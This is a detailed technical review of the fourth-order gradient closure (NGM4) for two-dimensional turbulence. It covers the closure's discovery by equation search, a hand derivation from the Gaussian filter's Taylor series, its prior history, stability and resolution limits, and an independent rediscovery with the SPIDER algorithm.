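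$$\tau_{xx}=\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial y}\right)^2\right]+\frac{\Delta^4}{288}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2\bar u}{\partial x^2}\right)^2+2\left(\frac{\partial^2\bar u}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial^2\bar u}{\partial y^2}\right)^2\right].$$

The equation has five terms from a library of 930. Their weights depend only on the filter width, so the equation has no constant to tune and does not depend on the Reynolds number. In a steady shear flow, where the velocity changes at a constant rate with height, the second derivatives are zero and NGM4 reduces to NGM2, which is exact for that flow.

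The added part is small for long waves. In a flow whose velocity varies as a single wave, its average contribution to $\tau_{xx}$ is $k^2\Delta^2/24$ times that of NGM2. This is 1.6% for a wavelength of ten filter widths and 10% for a wavelength of four. Most of the flow's energy is in long waves, so a search scored on the stress gains little from keeping the added terms.

Their effect on energy is easiest to see in the earlier example of an eddy that thins in a large-scale flow. Let the flow stretch the fluid from left to right, and squeeze it from top to bottom, at the rate $s$. In place of the thinned eddy, take thin layers that slide alternately left and right, with the filtered velocity $a\sin ky$. NGM2 gives no energy transfer. The added part gives a stress of $(\Delta^4/288)\,a^2k^4\sin^2 ky$ in the left–right direction, and its average energy transfer is

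$$\langle P\rangle_{\text{NGM4}}=-\frac{s\,a^2k^4\Delta^4}{576}.$$

The minus sign means backscatter, as for the thinning eddy. For a Gaussian filter, one can also work out the exact average in this flow:

$$\langle P\rangle_{\text{exact}}=-\frac{s\,a^2}{2}\left(e^z-1-z\right),\qquad z=\frac{k^2\Delta^2}{12}.$$

Dividing the transfer from each closure by the exact value gives these shares:

| Wavelength of the layers | NGM2 | NGM4 | NGM6 |
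|---|---|---|---|
| Four filter widths | 0% | 93% | 99.7% |
| Two filter widths | 0% | 75% | 95% |
| One filter width (the shortest wave on the grid) | 0% | 24% | 50% |

NGM6 adds a similar sum of products of third derivatives, with the weight $\Delta^6/10{,}368$. In this flow it is clearly better than NGM4 for short waves, although it barely improves the score in the L-curve. One possible reason is that a pattern correlation ignores overall size, so a closure can score well while transferring too little energy. Jakhar and colleagues still consider NGM4 more practical, because it performed about as well in their simulations and high derivatives can be hard to build into a solver.

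### Terms that never appeared

None of the formulas contained an eddy viscosity or a memory term, and Jakhar and colleagues conclude that a closure for these flows needs neither. The library also contained products of a first and a third derivative, such as $(\partial\bar u/\partial x)(\partial^3\bar u/\partial x^3)$. These products have the same units as the terms that NGM4 adds, but NGM4 contains none of them.

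The result for eddy viscosity depends partly on which terms the library contains. It includes single velocity gradients, which are enough to express an eddy viscosity of constant strength. It can't express Smagorinsky's formula exactly, because that formula multiplies the strain rate by $|S|$, which is a square root, and the library's terms are products of whole-number powers. Smagorinsky's formula would probably have failed even if the library had included it, because eddy viscosities match the true stress poorly.

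The evidence against memory is weaker. A material derivative measures how the flow is changing at one moment, so these candidates cannot represent a stress that depends on the flow at much earlier times. The regression still ranks terms by the stress alone, so it could miss a memory term that mattered for energy transfer but contributed almost nothing to the stress. Earlier searches stopped at NGM2 for the same reason.

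### What the algorithm did and what the people did

People made most of the decisions. They picked the flows and the filter, wrote the rule that generates the library, worked out that NGM2 transfers no energy, designed the new score, and recognised the result as part of a Taylor series. The algorithm searched the 930 candidates and fitted the weights. In the University of Chicago's announcement, Hassanzadeh says that "AI is not doing all of the discovering, but it is accelerating it". The team changed the score it used to choose among the algorithm's formulas, which is a smaller change than the announcement suggests when it says that the team asked the AI to incorporate the missing physics.

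Jakhar and colleagues nevertheless call the AI's role critical. They accept that someone could have derived the closure by hand decades ago, but say nobody did because it was unclear what was wrong with NGM2 and modellers had largely abandoned gradient closures in favour of stable eddy viscosities. They also write that nobody had pursued the expansion to higher order, though Eyink had already extended the two-dimensional stress to second derivatives. They say the connection with the higher-order Taylor series became clear only after the discovery. Hassanzadeh adds in the announcement that the discovery guided the team's mathematics and gave them confidence that pages of calculation were worth trying.

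By the time of their March 2024 abstract, Jakhar and colleagues had already run simulations with the higher-order terms of the Taylor series, which complicates this order of events. An unpublished search may have pointed them to those terms. In the published work, equation discovery first led the team to NGM2, and so back to a series that most modellers had abandoned. The 2025 search then tested the next terms of that series against hundreds of alternatives.

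## The same equation derived by hand

Anyone who knows the filter can use a Taylor series and some algebra to derive the formula that the search found. The derivation needs no data and makes no assumption about turbulence. It also explains why products of a first and a third derivative never appeared.

### Expanding the filter integral

The algebra is easiest to follow in one dimension, with two velocity components $u$ and $v$ that vary only with $x$. Let $V = \Delta^2/12$ be the variance of the Gaussian filter, and let subscripts stand for derivatives, so $u_{xx}$ is the second derivative of $u$.

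The filter averages $u$ over nearby points $x - r$. At each of these points,

$$u(x-r) = u - r\,u_x + \frac{r^2}{2}u_{xx} - \frac{r^3}{6}u_{xxx} + \frac{r^4}{24}u_{xxxx} - \dots,$$

where everything on the right is taken at $x$. The derivatives do not depend on $r$, so they come out of the filter integral, which leaves only the averages of the powers of $r$. Odd powers average to zero because the filter is symmetric. For a Gaussian, the average of $r^2$ is $V$ and the average of $r^4$ is $3V^2$. Therefore

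$$\bar u = u + \frac{V}{2}u_{xx} + \frac{V^2}{8}u_{xxxx} + \dots$$

The same expansion holds for any smooth field, including the product $uv$:

$$\overline{uv} = uv + \frac{V}{2}(uv)_{xx} + \frac{V^2}{8}(uv)_{xxxx} + \dots$$

The stress is the difference between $\overline{uv}$ and $\bar u\bar v$. After one applies the product rule and subtracts, most terms cancel and these remain:

$$\tau = V u_x v_x + \frac{V^2}{2}\left(u_x v_{xxx} + u_{xx}v_{xx} + u_{xxx}v_x\right) + \dots$$

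An LES cannot use this result yet, because it contains the unfiltered velocities. To replace them, differentiate the expansions of $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ once and multiply:

$$\bar u_x\bar v_x = u_x v_x + \frac{V}{2}\left(u_x v_{xxx} + u_{xxx}v_x\right) + \dots$$

The filtered product $V\bar u_x\bar v_x$ therefore already contains the products of first and third derivatives, with exactly the weight they have in the stress. Only the product of second derivatives is left over. In that product, exchanging unfiltered for filtered velocities makes a difference only at order $V^3$, so

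$$\tau = V\,\bar u_x\bar v_x + \frac{V^2}{2}\,\bar u_{xx}\bar v_{xx} + \dots$$

This is NGM4 in one dimension. In their 2023 paper, Jakhar and colleagues followed the same steps but stopped after the first term, which gives NGM2.

### Every order at once

Carrying the algebra further soon becomes tedious, but there is a shortcut that gives all the terms. Take two waves, $e^{ipx}$ and $e^{iqx}$. The filter multiplies a wave of wavenumber $k$ by $e^{-Vk^2/2}$. The product of the two waves has wavenumber $p+q$, so the filter multiplies it by

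$$e^{-V(p+q)^2/2} = e^{-Vp^2/2}\;e^{-Vq^2/2}\;e^{-Vpq}.$$

The first two factors are the filter's effect on each wave separately, so together they give the product of the filtered waves. The third factor is the correction, which expands to $1 - Vpq + (Vpq)^2/2! - \dots$. Multiplying by $-pq$ is the same as differentiating each wave once, so the $V^n$ term contains the $n$th derivative of both waves. The leading 1 gives $\bar u\bar v$, which is subtracted in the definition of the stress, so the remaining terms add up to the stress.

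In two or three dimensions, $pq$ becomes the dot product of two wave vectors, which adds a sum over directions. Since a smooth field is a sum of waves, the general result is

$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial\bar u_j}{\partial x_k} + \frac{1}{2!}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^2\frac{\partial^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_k\partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2\bar u_j}{\partial x_k\partial x_l} + \frac{1}{3!}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^3\frac{\partial^3\bar u_i}{\partial x_k\partial x_l\partial x_m}\frac{\partial^3\bar u_j}{\partial x_k\partial x_l\partial x_m} + \dots$$

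NGM2, NGM4 and NGM6 keep one, two and three terms. The weights come only from the filter's averages of $r^2$, $r^4$ and so on. If the filter is wider in one direction than in another, each derivative is weighted by the filter's variance in that derivative's direction.

The fourth-order term does depend on the shape of the filter. A box filter has the same variance as the Gaussian, so it gives the same NGM2. But its average of $r^4$ is $\Delta^4/80$ instead of $\Delta^4/48$, and the products of first and third derivatives no longer cancel. In one dimension, the fourth-order part becomes

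$$\frac{\Delta^4}{720}\left(\bar u_{xx}\bar v_{xx} - \bar u_x\bar v_{xxx} - \bar u_{xxx}\bar v_x\right).$$

The NGM4 closure is therefore specific to Gaussian filters. A search on box-filtered data that reached fourth order should find a different formula.

Since $u$ and $v$ need not be velocities, replacing one of them with the temperature $\theta$ extends the heat flux closure to fourth order as well:

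$$J_i = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial\bar\theta}{\partial x_k} + \frac{\Delta^4}{288}\frac{\partial^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_k\partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2\bar\theta}{\partial x_k\partial x_l} + \dots$$

The transport of salt or moisture by small eddies has the same form. A process that is not a product of two fields, such as condensation that starts at a threshold, needs another approach.

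The series is also not biased towards draining energy rather than returning it. Reversing every velocity leaves the stress unchanged, because each term multiplies two velocity derivatives, but it reverses the strain rate and hence the energy transfer. So if NGM4 drains energy from a flow, it returns the same amount when the flow is reversed, whereas an eddy viscosity drains energy in both cases. A simulation with NGM4 can therefore lose the right amount of energy only if the flow itself produces an arrangement of small eddies in which draining outweighs return.

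### A shear flow with a known stress

A simple flow shows what the second term adds. Let the fluid slide left and right in layers, with $u = \sin ky$ and $v = 0$, and choose the filter so that $k^2\Delta^2/12 = 0.5$. One wavelength is then about 2.6 filter widths. The filtered velocity is $\bar u = a\sin ky$, where $a^2 = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. Filtering $\sin^2 ky$ and subtracting $\bar u^2$ gives the exact stress:

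$$\tau_{xx} = \tfrac12\left(1-a^2\right)\left(1+a^2\cos 2ky\right).$$

The closures give

$$\tau_{xx}^{\text{NGM2}} = 0.5\,a^2\cos^2 ky, \qquad \tau_{xx}^{\text{NGM4}} = 0.5\,a^2\cos^2 ky + 0.125\,a^2\sin^2 ky.$$

| | Exact | NGM2 | NGM4 | NGM6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the velocity is zero | 0.316 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.316 |
| Where the velocity peaks | 0.077 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.196 |

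At a peak, the velocity has zero slope, so NGM2 predicts zero stress. But the filter averages over the lower velocities on both sides of the peak, so the actual stress is not zero. NGM4 also uses the second derivative, which is largest at the peak, and recovers nearly all of the stress.

The pattern correlation does not reflect this error. The exact stress and NGM2 are both a constant plus a positive multiple of $\cos 2ky$, so their correlation is exactly 1, even though NGM2 gives zero stress at the peaks and is 23% too low on average.

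This example tests only how well the closures reconstruct the stress. Energy transfer in this flow is zero for the exact stress and for every closure in the table, because the only nonzero stress is $\tau_{xx}$ and the only nonzero strain rate is $S_{xy}$. The stress also exerts no net force on the fluid, because it does not vary in the $x$ direction. The layers transfer energy only when a larger flow stretches them, as in the earlier example of thin layers in a straining flow.

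### Leonard, cross and Reynolds stresses

Another way to understand the truncations is to ask which motions produce the stress. Split the velocity into its filtered part and the remainder, $u_i = \bar u_i + u_i'$, and write $T(a,b) = \overline{ab} - \bar a\bar b$ for the quantity that defines the stress. Then

$$\tau_{ij} = \underbrace{T(\bar u_i,\bar u_j)}_{\text{Leonard}} + \underbrace{T(\bar u_i,u_j') + T(u_i',\bar u_j)}_{\text{cross}} + \underbrace{T(u_i',u_j')}_{\text{Reynolds}}.$$

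The Leonard stress comes from the filtered velocity interacting with itself, the cross stress from the filtered velocity interacting with the remainder, and the Reynolds stress from the remainder alone. Leonard introduced a similar split in 1975, but two of its parts depended on the observer's speed. Massimo Germano published the corrected version above in 1986.

The first formula for $\bar u$ gives the size of each part. To leading order, the remainder is $u_i' \approx -\tfrac{\Delta^2}{24}\nabla^2\bar u_i$, so each $u'$ in a product adds a factor of $\Delta^2$. The Leonard stress therefore starts at order $\Delta^2$, the cross stress at $\Delta^4$ and the Reynolds stress at $\Delta^6$. At order $\Delta^4$, the Leonard and cross stresses both contain products of first and third derivatives, with opposite signs. These products cancel in the sum, which leaves NGM4.

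Jakhar and colleagues accordingly say that NGM4 represents the Leonard and cross stresses and that NGM6 adds the Reynolds stress. In the shear flow $u = \sin ky$, if the filter multiplies the wave's amplitude by $a$, the Leonard, cross and Reynolds stresses make up $a^2$, $2a(1-a)$ and $(1-a)^2$ of the total stress. As a check, the table compares these shares with the part of the average stress that each closure captures.

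| Wavelength | Leonard | Cross | Reynolds | NGM2 | NGM4 | NGM6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four filter widths | 81% | 18% | 1% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.6 filter widths | 61% | 34% | 5% | 77% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Two filter widths | 44% | 45% | 11% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| One filter width | 4% | 31% | 65% | 13% | 34% | 57% |

The description of NGM4 is quite accurate here, because NGM4's share of the total stress stays within about three percentage points of the combined share of the Leonard and cross stresses. NGM2 always gives more than the Leonard stress alone. For the shortest waves, most of the stress is Reynolds stress, and even NGM6 misses over 40% of the total.

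NGM6's extra term is not the Reynolds stress itself. Ugliotti and colleagues give the leading part of the Reynolds stress as

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^6}{6912}\,\frac{\partial\nabla^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial\nabla^2\bar u_j}{\partial x_k} + \dots$$

In one dimension, this is 1.5 times NGM6's extra term. The sixth-order remainders of the Leonard and cross stresses are negative and account for the difference. Ugliotti and colleagues also warn that adding higher orders soon becomes pointless on a coarse grid, because errors in the derivatives spoil the series. They could not recover a sixth-order term in their own search.

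Measurements from DNS show the same order. With Gaussian and box filters, Jakhar and colleagues found in 2023 that the Leonard stress was the largest part, followed by the cross stress and then the Reynolds stress. The Reynolds stress's share grew as the filter widened. They warn that a closure trained on the Reynolds stress alone, the most familiar part, can be much too weak. The balance also depends on the flow. They cite simulations of the tropics on a 3 km grid in which the Reynolds stress dominated the vertical transport of east–west momentum, while the Leonard stress dominated the horizontal transport.

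### What was known before 2025

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Jakhar and colleagues make two statements that are wrong about the mathematics. They write that the expansion of the gradient model to higher orders "had not been previously pursued", and they add in the abstract that earlier analytical work had found only the second-order expansion.

Yeo and Bedford published the series for the Gaussian filter in 1988, and Leonard derived it independently and published it in 1997. *Testing of a new mixed model for LES* (Winckelmans, Wray and Vasilyev, 1998) gives Leonard's series for the stress up to the product of third derivatives. In that paper, $\Delta^2$ is the filter's variance, which is $\Delta^2/12$ in the Chicago notation. With that change, the formula matches NGM6 term for term, and its first two terms are NGM4.

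In 2001, Carati, Winckelmans and Jeanmart extended the series to a wide class of smooth filters, including the box filter. They also separated the effect of the filter, which the series describes exactly, from the effect of the coarse grid, which destroys information and has no exact formula. The 2025 paper cites this work for the poor correlation of eddy viscosities with the true stress, rather than for the series, and cites Leonard's 1997 paper for the high correlation of NGM2.

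Winckelmans and colleagues say they used only the first term in their simulations because more terms would have taken too much memory and computing time in three dimensions. NGM2 needs nine velocity derivatives at each point, the next term needs another 18, and the one after that another 30. In two dimensions, the numbers are only four, six and eight.

They also had less reason to add the next term. In three dimensions NGM2 does transfer energy, and in their tests on decaying turbulence its correlation with the true stress was 0.92. Germano's dynamic procedure gave a coefficient 1.005 times the theoretical value, or 0.954 times with a filter twice as wide. Their LES with NGM2 alone also did not blow up, unlike those in many other studies. They suggested that the directions of negative viscosity kept changing, so no wave grew for long. But NGM2 drained too little energy, so they added a dynamic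 Smagorinsky term instead of more terms from the series.

Ida and Oshima (2006), in *Generalized theory for numerical instability of the Gaussian-filtered Navier-Stokes equations*, wrote out the full infinite series for any two fields, crediting Yeo and others. They used it to ask whether a closure with no error at all would run stably, and concluded that it might not if the filter is too wide. Their argument is simplest for a steady shear $U = sy$ with a small wave on top of it. The filtered equations make the wave grow or decay at the rate

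$$\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,s\,k_xk_y - \nu\left(k_x^2+k_y^2\right),$$

where $k_x$ and $k_y$ are the wave's two wavenumbers. Waves at 45 degrees to the flow grow if $s\Delta^2$ exceeds $24\nu$. Higher terms of the series cannot prevent this, because they contain higher derivatives of the steady flow, which are zero for a uniform shear.

Some of that growth is real, because the shear tilts short waves and makes them longer, so the filter damps them less. The danger is that numerical errors grow in the same way. Ida and Oshima left out interactions between the fluctuations and assumed finite-difference methods, so their result does not show that NGM4 must fail.

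Eyink's extension of the two-dimensional stress to second derivatives, also from 2006, is closest to the Chicago paper in its physics. Eyink expanded the stress in both eddy size and derivative order. The result differs from NGM4 because it includes contributions from eddies smaller than the filter width, which an LES does not resolve. But Eyink had published the central physical point, that the inverse cascade requires second derivatives, 19 years before the preprint. The 2025 paper cites one of Eyink's two 2006 papers, among studies in which gradient closures led to unstable simulations.

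Jakhar and colleagues added evidence that the next term of an old series is worth using in two-dimensional turbulence. Besides conducting the search, they ran NGM4 and NGM6 inside simulations, whereas Winckelmans and colleagues had tested only the first term. Elsewhere in their paper, Jakhar and colleagues call the closure "analytically derivable, yet previously ignored", which is much closer to the historical record.

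## How the equation performed in the Chicago tests

Jakhar and colleagues compared NGM2, NGM4 and NGM6 with three eddy-viscosity closures: Smagorinsky's with its usual constant, and the clipped dynamic versions of Smagorinsky's and Leith's. They used the same four stirred flows as in the equation search, on LES grids with 128 or 512 points along each side.

### Offline results

On filtered DNS, NGM4's stress had a pattern correlation of about 0.99 with the true stress. NGM4 and NGM6 also reproduced the map of enstrophy transfer almost perfectly, but were less accurate on energy transfer. Averaged over the square and all four flows, NGM4 gave about 62% of the true energy transfer and NGM6 about 78%, while NGM2 gave none.

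The energy transfer predicted by the eddy-viscosity models correlated negatively with the true transfer. Smagorinsky's formula drains energy in proportion to the cube of the strain rate, so it predicts the most drain where the strain is strongest. The negative correlation means that the true drain in those places tends to be weaker than average or to be replaced by backscatter.

The negative values show only that the drain is in the wrong places, though Jakhar and colleagues read them as a sign of excessive drain. Guan, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of excess in *Online learning of eddy-viscosity and backscattering closures for geophysical turbulence*. They tested the same three eddy viscosities on eight related flows and found that these closures overestimated the average energy transfer by a factor of ten, and sometimes a hundred.

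The researchers chose NGM4's formula partly for its offline energy score, so that score is not independent evidence. The online tests are fairer because the search never ran an LES.

### What the missing 38% means

Where NGM4's transfer is too weak, the resolved eddies either lose too little energy or get too little back. The overall effect on the flow depends on which direction of transfer is larger on average, which can be calculated from the energy and enstrophy budgets.

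Suppose the stirring supplies energy at the rate $F$, all at wavenumber $k_f$, and drag and viscosity remove it at the rate $D(k)$ from each wavenumber $k$. In a steady flow, the losses add up to $F$. Enstrophy has to balance too, so the average of $k^2$ over the losses equals $k_f^2$. The Gaussian filter multiplies every energy term at wavenumber $k$ by $e^{-k^2\Delta^2/12}$. The difference between what the filtered flow gains and what it loses must pass to the unresolved eddies:

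$$\langle P\rangle = F\,e^{-k_f^2\Delta^2/12} - \sum_k D(k)\,e^{-k^2\Delta^2/12}.$$

The losses occur in eddies both larger and smaller than the stirring. As a function of $k^2$, the exponential is convex, so its average over that spread is larger than its value at the average. The second term therefore exceeds the first, and $\langle P\rangle$ is negative. With a Gaussian filter, then, the resolved eddies of such a flow gain energy from the unresolved ones on average. NGM4 returns too little of it, and an eddy viscosity has the wrong sign altogether. (With a sharp wavenumber cutoff, which Guan and colleagues used in 2024, the average is a small drain.)

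The net energy transfer is small and cannot exceed $F(1-e^{-k_f^2\Delta^2/12})$ in size. That limit is 1.3% of the energy supply for stirring with four waves across the square and a 128-point grid, as in some of the group's companion studies, and 3.1% for 25 waves and a 512-point grid. A 38% shortfall in the transfer is therefore at most 0.5% of the supply in the first case and 1.2% in the second. Errors at individual points can be much larger, because gains and losses largely cancel in the average.

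Most of the missing transfer probably involves eddies close to the filter width in length. In the earlier example of thin layers in a straining flow, NGM4 gave 93% of the true transfer for layers four filter widths long but only 24% for layers one filter width long. If 55% of the transfer came from the longer layers and 45% from the shorter ones, NGM4 would give 62% overall and NGM6 77%. These values are close to those in the Chicago tests, although real turbulence has eddies of every length.

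### Inside a simulation

Every LES with NGM2 became unstable, regardless of the flow or grid. Simulations with NGM4 and NGM6 stayed stable over long runs if the grid was fine enough.

| Measure | NGM4 and NGM6 | Eddy viscosities |
|---|---|---|
| Common vorticity values | Match filtered DNS | Less accurate in some cases |
| Extreme vorticity values | Match filtered DNS | Too rare, especially in cases 3 and 4 |
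| Short-term forecasts of vorticity | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Average energy and enstrophy | Closer to filtered DNS | Further from filtered DNS |
| Spectra, largest eddies | Close to filtered DNS | Too little energy and enstrophy |
| Spectra, smallest resolved eddies | No clear winner | No clear winner |

The forecasts compare the LES with filtered DNS eddy by eddy, before chaos makes the two diverge. This is a stricter test than comparing long-run averages, in which errors at different places can cancel.

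The tie in the last row is a little surprising. A closure affects the smallest resolved eddies most directly, so one might have expected NGM4's better stress to show up there first. Its advantage appeared instead at the largest scales, where Jakhar and colleagues attribute the eddy viscosities' deficit to excessive drain.

NGM6 was no more stable or accurate online than NGM4, although it had done better offline. One possible reason, based on the energy budget, is that raising the share of the transfer from 62% to 78% changes the flow's energy supply by at most half a percent. In the shear flow discussed earlier, NGM4 also captured 99% of the average stress for waves four filter widths long, so another term could add little. NGM6's third derivatives matter mainly for the shortest waves, where a coarse simulation is least reliable.

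### Why eddy viscosity loses the extremes

The most extreme vorticity values occur in the cores of strong vortices. In a perfectly circular vortex, each ring of fluid slides past its neighbours, and an eddy viscosity adds friction between them. This friction slows the fast rings, speeds up the slow ones and spreads the vorticity outwards, which lowers the peak.

The true subgrid stress exerts no shear between the rings of a circular vortex. Reflecting the vortex in a line through its centre reverses its spin, and any shear stress between rings would change sign under this reflection. But the stress is made of products of two velocities, so reversing the spin leaves it unchanged. The shear stress must therefore be zero. The same argument holds for every term of the Taylor series, so NGM4 does not change a circular vortex either.

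How quickly friction wears a vortex down depends on its size. If the vorticity starts out proportional to $e^{-r^2/R^2}$ and the eddy viscosity $\nu_e$ is constant, the peak after a time $t$ is

$$\omega_{\text{peak}}(t) = \frac{\omega_{\text{peak}}(0)}{1+4\nu_e t/R^2}.$$

With Smagorinsky's value, $\nu_e = (0.17\Delta)^2|S|$, a vortex with a radius of two filter widths loses 22% of its peak vorticity in a time of $10/|S|$, while one with a radius of eight filter widths loses 2%. This fits the Chicago results, in which the eddy viscosities did worst in the two cases with finer stirring. Real vortices also merge and tear one another apart, which this calculation leaves out.

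### Baselines that were missing

Modellers commonly use these three eddy viscosities, but better closures were available. In their 2024 study, Guan and colleagues had tuned several closures online, adjusting the constants until the LES energy spectrum matched that of a short DNS. Each round consisted of ten simulations with different constants, and ten rounds or fewer were usually enough.

Their tuned constant for Smagorinsky's closure was about 0.12 in all eight flows, compared with the usual 0.17. They also defined the filter width as one grid spacing, whereas the 2025 paper uses two. The viscosity depends on the square of $C_s\Delta$, so by these definitions the fixed-constant baseline in the 2025 tests was about eight times as viscous as the tuned version. The choice of constant therefore explains some of the baseline's failure on extremes. This objection does not apply to the dynamic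 closures, which calculate their own coefficients.

Guan and colleagues also tuned the Jansen–Held scheme, and the best fit returned about 95% of the drained energy. Simulations with the tuned scheme matched the vorticity distribution well, including the extremes, in every flow except the one with the coarsest grid relative to the DNS. The tuned scheme also gave better average energy transfers than any of the eddy viscosities, but in half of the flows those transfers were two to three times too small.

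Jakhar and colleagues did not include this scheme in their comparison, even though Guan and Hassanzadeh worked on both studies. The comparison therefore does not show whether NGM4 gets the extremes right more often than a well-tuned backscatter closure. NGM4 does have the advantage of needing no tuning, and it reproduces the stress itself.

### How coarse the grid can be

The main restriction on NGM4 is grid resolution. Jakhar and colleagues found that simulations with NGM4 and NGM6 were stable over long runs only if the grid resolved more than 80% of the enstrophy in the DNS. They compare this to the 80% rule of thumb for kinetic energy and regard it as a normal limitation of LES.

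It is a much harsher condition, because enstrophy gives small eddies $k^2$ times as much weight. How much harsher depends on how steeply the energy spectrum falls. Suppose the spectrum is a simple power law that runs from the largest eddies, at wavenumber 1, to the smallest, at wavenumber 1,000. To reach 80%, the grid then has to resolve waves up to these wavenumbers:

| Energy spectrum | For 80% of the energy | For 80% of the enstrophy |
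|---|---|---|
| $k^{-4}$ | 1.7 | 5 |
| $k^{-3}$ (theory for the direct enstrophy cascade) | 2.2 | 251 |
| $k^{-5/3}$ (Kolmogorov's theory in three dimensions) | 11 | 846 |

With the $k^{-3}$ spectrum, every doubling of the wavenumber adds the same amount of enstrophy, so the condition allows a grid only four times coarser in each direction than one that resolves everything. A slightly steeper spectrum would allow a much coarser grid. In three dimensions, the same condition would require nearly a full direct numerical simulation (DNS), so it would not be a practical guide.

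The condition is also hard to check in advance, because working out what share of the enstrophy a grid resolves requires a DNS or a good estimate of the spectrum at scales the model leaves out. It was observed in four flows, and there is no theory to predict when it should hold. Ugliotti and colleagues later found that NGM4 without extra damping became unstable at higher Reynolds numbers.

Simulations with eddy viscosities remain stable on coarser grids. In the 2024 calibration study, Guan and colleagues ran them with as few as 32 points along each side, 32 times fewer than in the DNS. The results at that resolution were poor, but a modeller without the computing power for a finer grid may prefer a poor simulation to an unstable one.

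### The announcement and the evidence

In its announcement, the University of Chicago credits the new equation with predicting extreme events "like strong cyclones". These cyclones are intense vortices in an idealised two-dimensional flow. The researchers call their flows a prototype of the atmospheric circulation, where the tails of the vorticity distribution represent extreme weather. The equation gave the right frequency of such vortices over a long simulation, which is different from forecasting a particular storm. The short-term forecasts were of the whole vorticity field.

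The university also says the equation uses much less computing power than "a traditional computational model". That is true if the traditional model is a DNS. Jakhar and colleagues give no run times, so the reduction can only be estimated. If the LES takes time steps ten times as long as the DNS, as in the group's other studies, it makes 160 times fewer point updates on a grid four times coarser in each direction, and 640 times fewer on a grid eight times coarser.

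Computing the closure offsets some of that saving. In a spectral solver such as Py2D, Fourier transforms account for most of the computation. A time step without the closure needs about five, and NGM4 adds about nine, seven for velocity derivatives and two for combinations of the stress. Each step would then take almost three times as long, leaving an estimated 60- to 230-fold saving.

Most of this saving comes from the coarse grid, so any closure that runs stably on the same grid gets it too. Ugliotti and colleagues compared the speed of several closures by timing simple implementations on grids with 128 to 1,024 points along each side. Their model, NGMR, ran about twice as fast as the dynamic Smagorinsky closure and somewhat slower than NGM4. This makes NGM4 roughly three to four times as fast as the dynamic Smagorinsky closure, which has to filter the flow a second time. They did not time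 the fixed-constant Smagorinsky closure, which needs no second derivatives and is probably faster than NGM4.

Those timings are for equal grids. If NGM4 needs a grid twice as fine to stay stable, it must update four times as many points and take about twice as many time steps. That is about eight times the work, which more than cancels its speed advantage over the dynamic closure.

The model has no adjustable parameters, although Jakhar says in the announcement that it "generalizes well and doesn't have many parameters". The paper calls it generalizable because no coefficient is tuned to the flow. NGM2 is just as generalizable by that definition, but it blew up in every simulation.

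There is less evidence for the stronger claim that simulations with NGM4 stay accurate in flows the researchers had not used to find it. Separate searches in four flows led to the same formula, which is a good sign, but the online tests used the same four flows. When the university announced the equation, the team was still working with other groups to test it in simulations of ocean currents.

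## Independent discovery and harder tests at Georgia Tech, 2025 to 2026

Within months of the Chicago preprint, a second group found NGM4, tested it under harder conditions and proposed a successor. The group was Brandon Choi, Matteo Ugliotti, Mateo Reynoso and Roman Grigoriev of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Daniel Gurevich of the University of California, Los Angeles. They posted a short letter in November 2025, since published in *Physical Review E*, and a longer paper in February 2026, which they revised in October.

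Choi and colleagues seem to have reached the formula on their own. In the November version of their letter, they cite the Chicago group's 2024 study, so they knew that NGM2 transfers no energy in two dimensions. They do not cite the September preprint, and they write that NGM4, which they call the LC model, has no counterpart in the turbulence literature. That was wrong, because Leonard's series had contained it since 1997.

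### How SPIDER searches

The group's algorithm is SPIDER, short for sparse physics-informed discovery of empirical relations. In earlier studies, it recovered the known equations of channel flow and convection from data. Like the relevance vector machine, it picks a few terms from a library, but builds the library and evaluates the terms differently.

SPIDER combines the chosen fields and their derivatives into candidate terms, then sorts these into libraries by how they change when the flow is rotated or reflected. Rotating the flow leaves pressure unchanged, for example, but turns a stress with it. Each library contains only one kind of term because an equation can only equate quantities that change in the same way. SPIDER uses two libraries for the subgrid stress, one for the part that pushes equally in all directions and one for the rest. Each search returns a formula for one whole part,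 whereas the Chicago team had searched for the stress's three components separately.

The two velocity components have four first derivatives, which form ten different products of two. In an incompressible two-dimensional flow, these symmetries allow only one combination of those products in the second part of the stress. That combination is the vorticity times the strain rate turned by 45 degrees, which is the pattern of NGM2. A stress at 45 degrees to the stretching transfers no energy. So a closure that respects these symmetries and is built only from products of two first derivatives cannot transfer energy in two dimensions, whatever its coefficients.

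SPIDER then averages each candidate over many small regions of space and time, using a smooth weight $w$ that falls to zero at the edges of the region. Where a derivative acts on a whole term $q$, integration by parts moves it onto the weight:

$$\int w\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}\,dV = -\int q\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}\,dV.$$

The weight is a known function with exact derivatives, so the algorithm avoids differentiating $q$, which would magnify its errors. The Chicago team had dealt with the same problem by computing with extra digits.

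Finally, a regression finds the best formula with one term, with two terms and so on. The coefficients are constant within each data set, so the researchers repeat the search on many data sets to learn how the coefficients depend on viscosity and filter width.

Ugliotti and colleagues took their data from three flows: one full of small vortices (F1), one with a few large vortices (F2) and one they had stirred at large scales (F3). They ran each at three viscosities without further stirring, on DNS grids with 2,048 or 4,096 points per side. They also used SPIDER to check that every DNS satisfied the Navier–Stokes equations.

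### NGM4 without an energy score

The first search gave NGM2 for every flow and filter width, with a coefficient close to $\Delta^2/12$. Ugliotti and colleagues then subtracted NGM2 from the true stress, searched again on the remainder, and found the sum of products of second derivatives, with a coefficient close to $\Delta^4/288$. Adding the two results gives NGM4. Neither search scored candidates on energy transfer.

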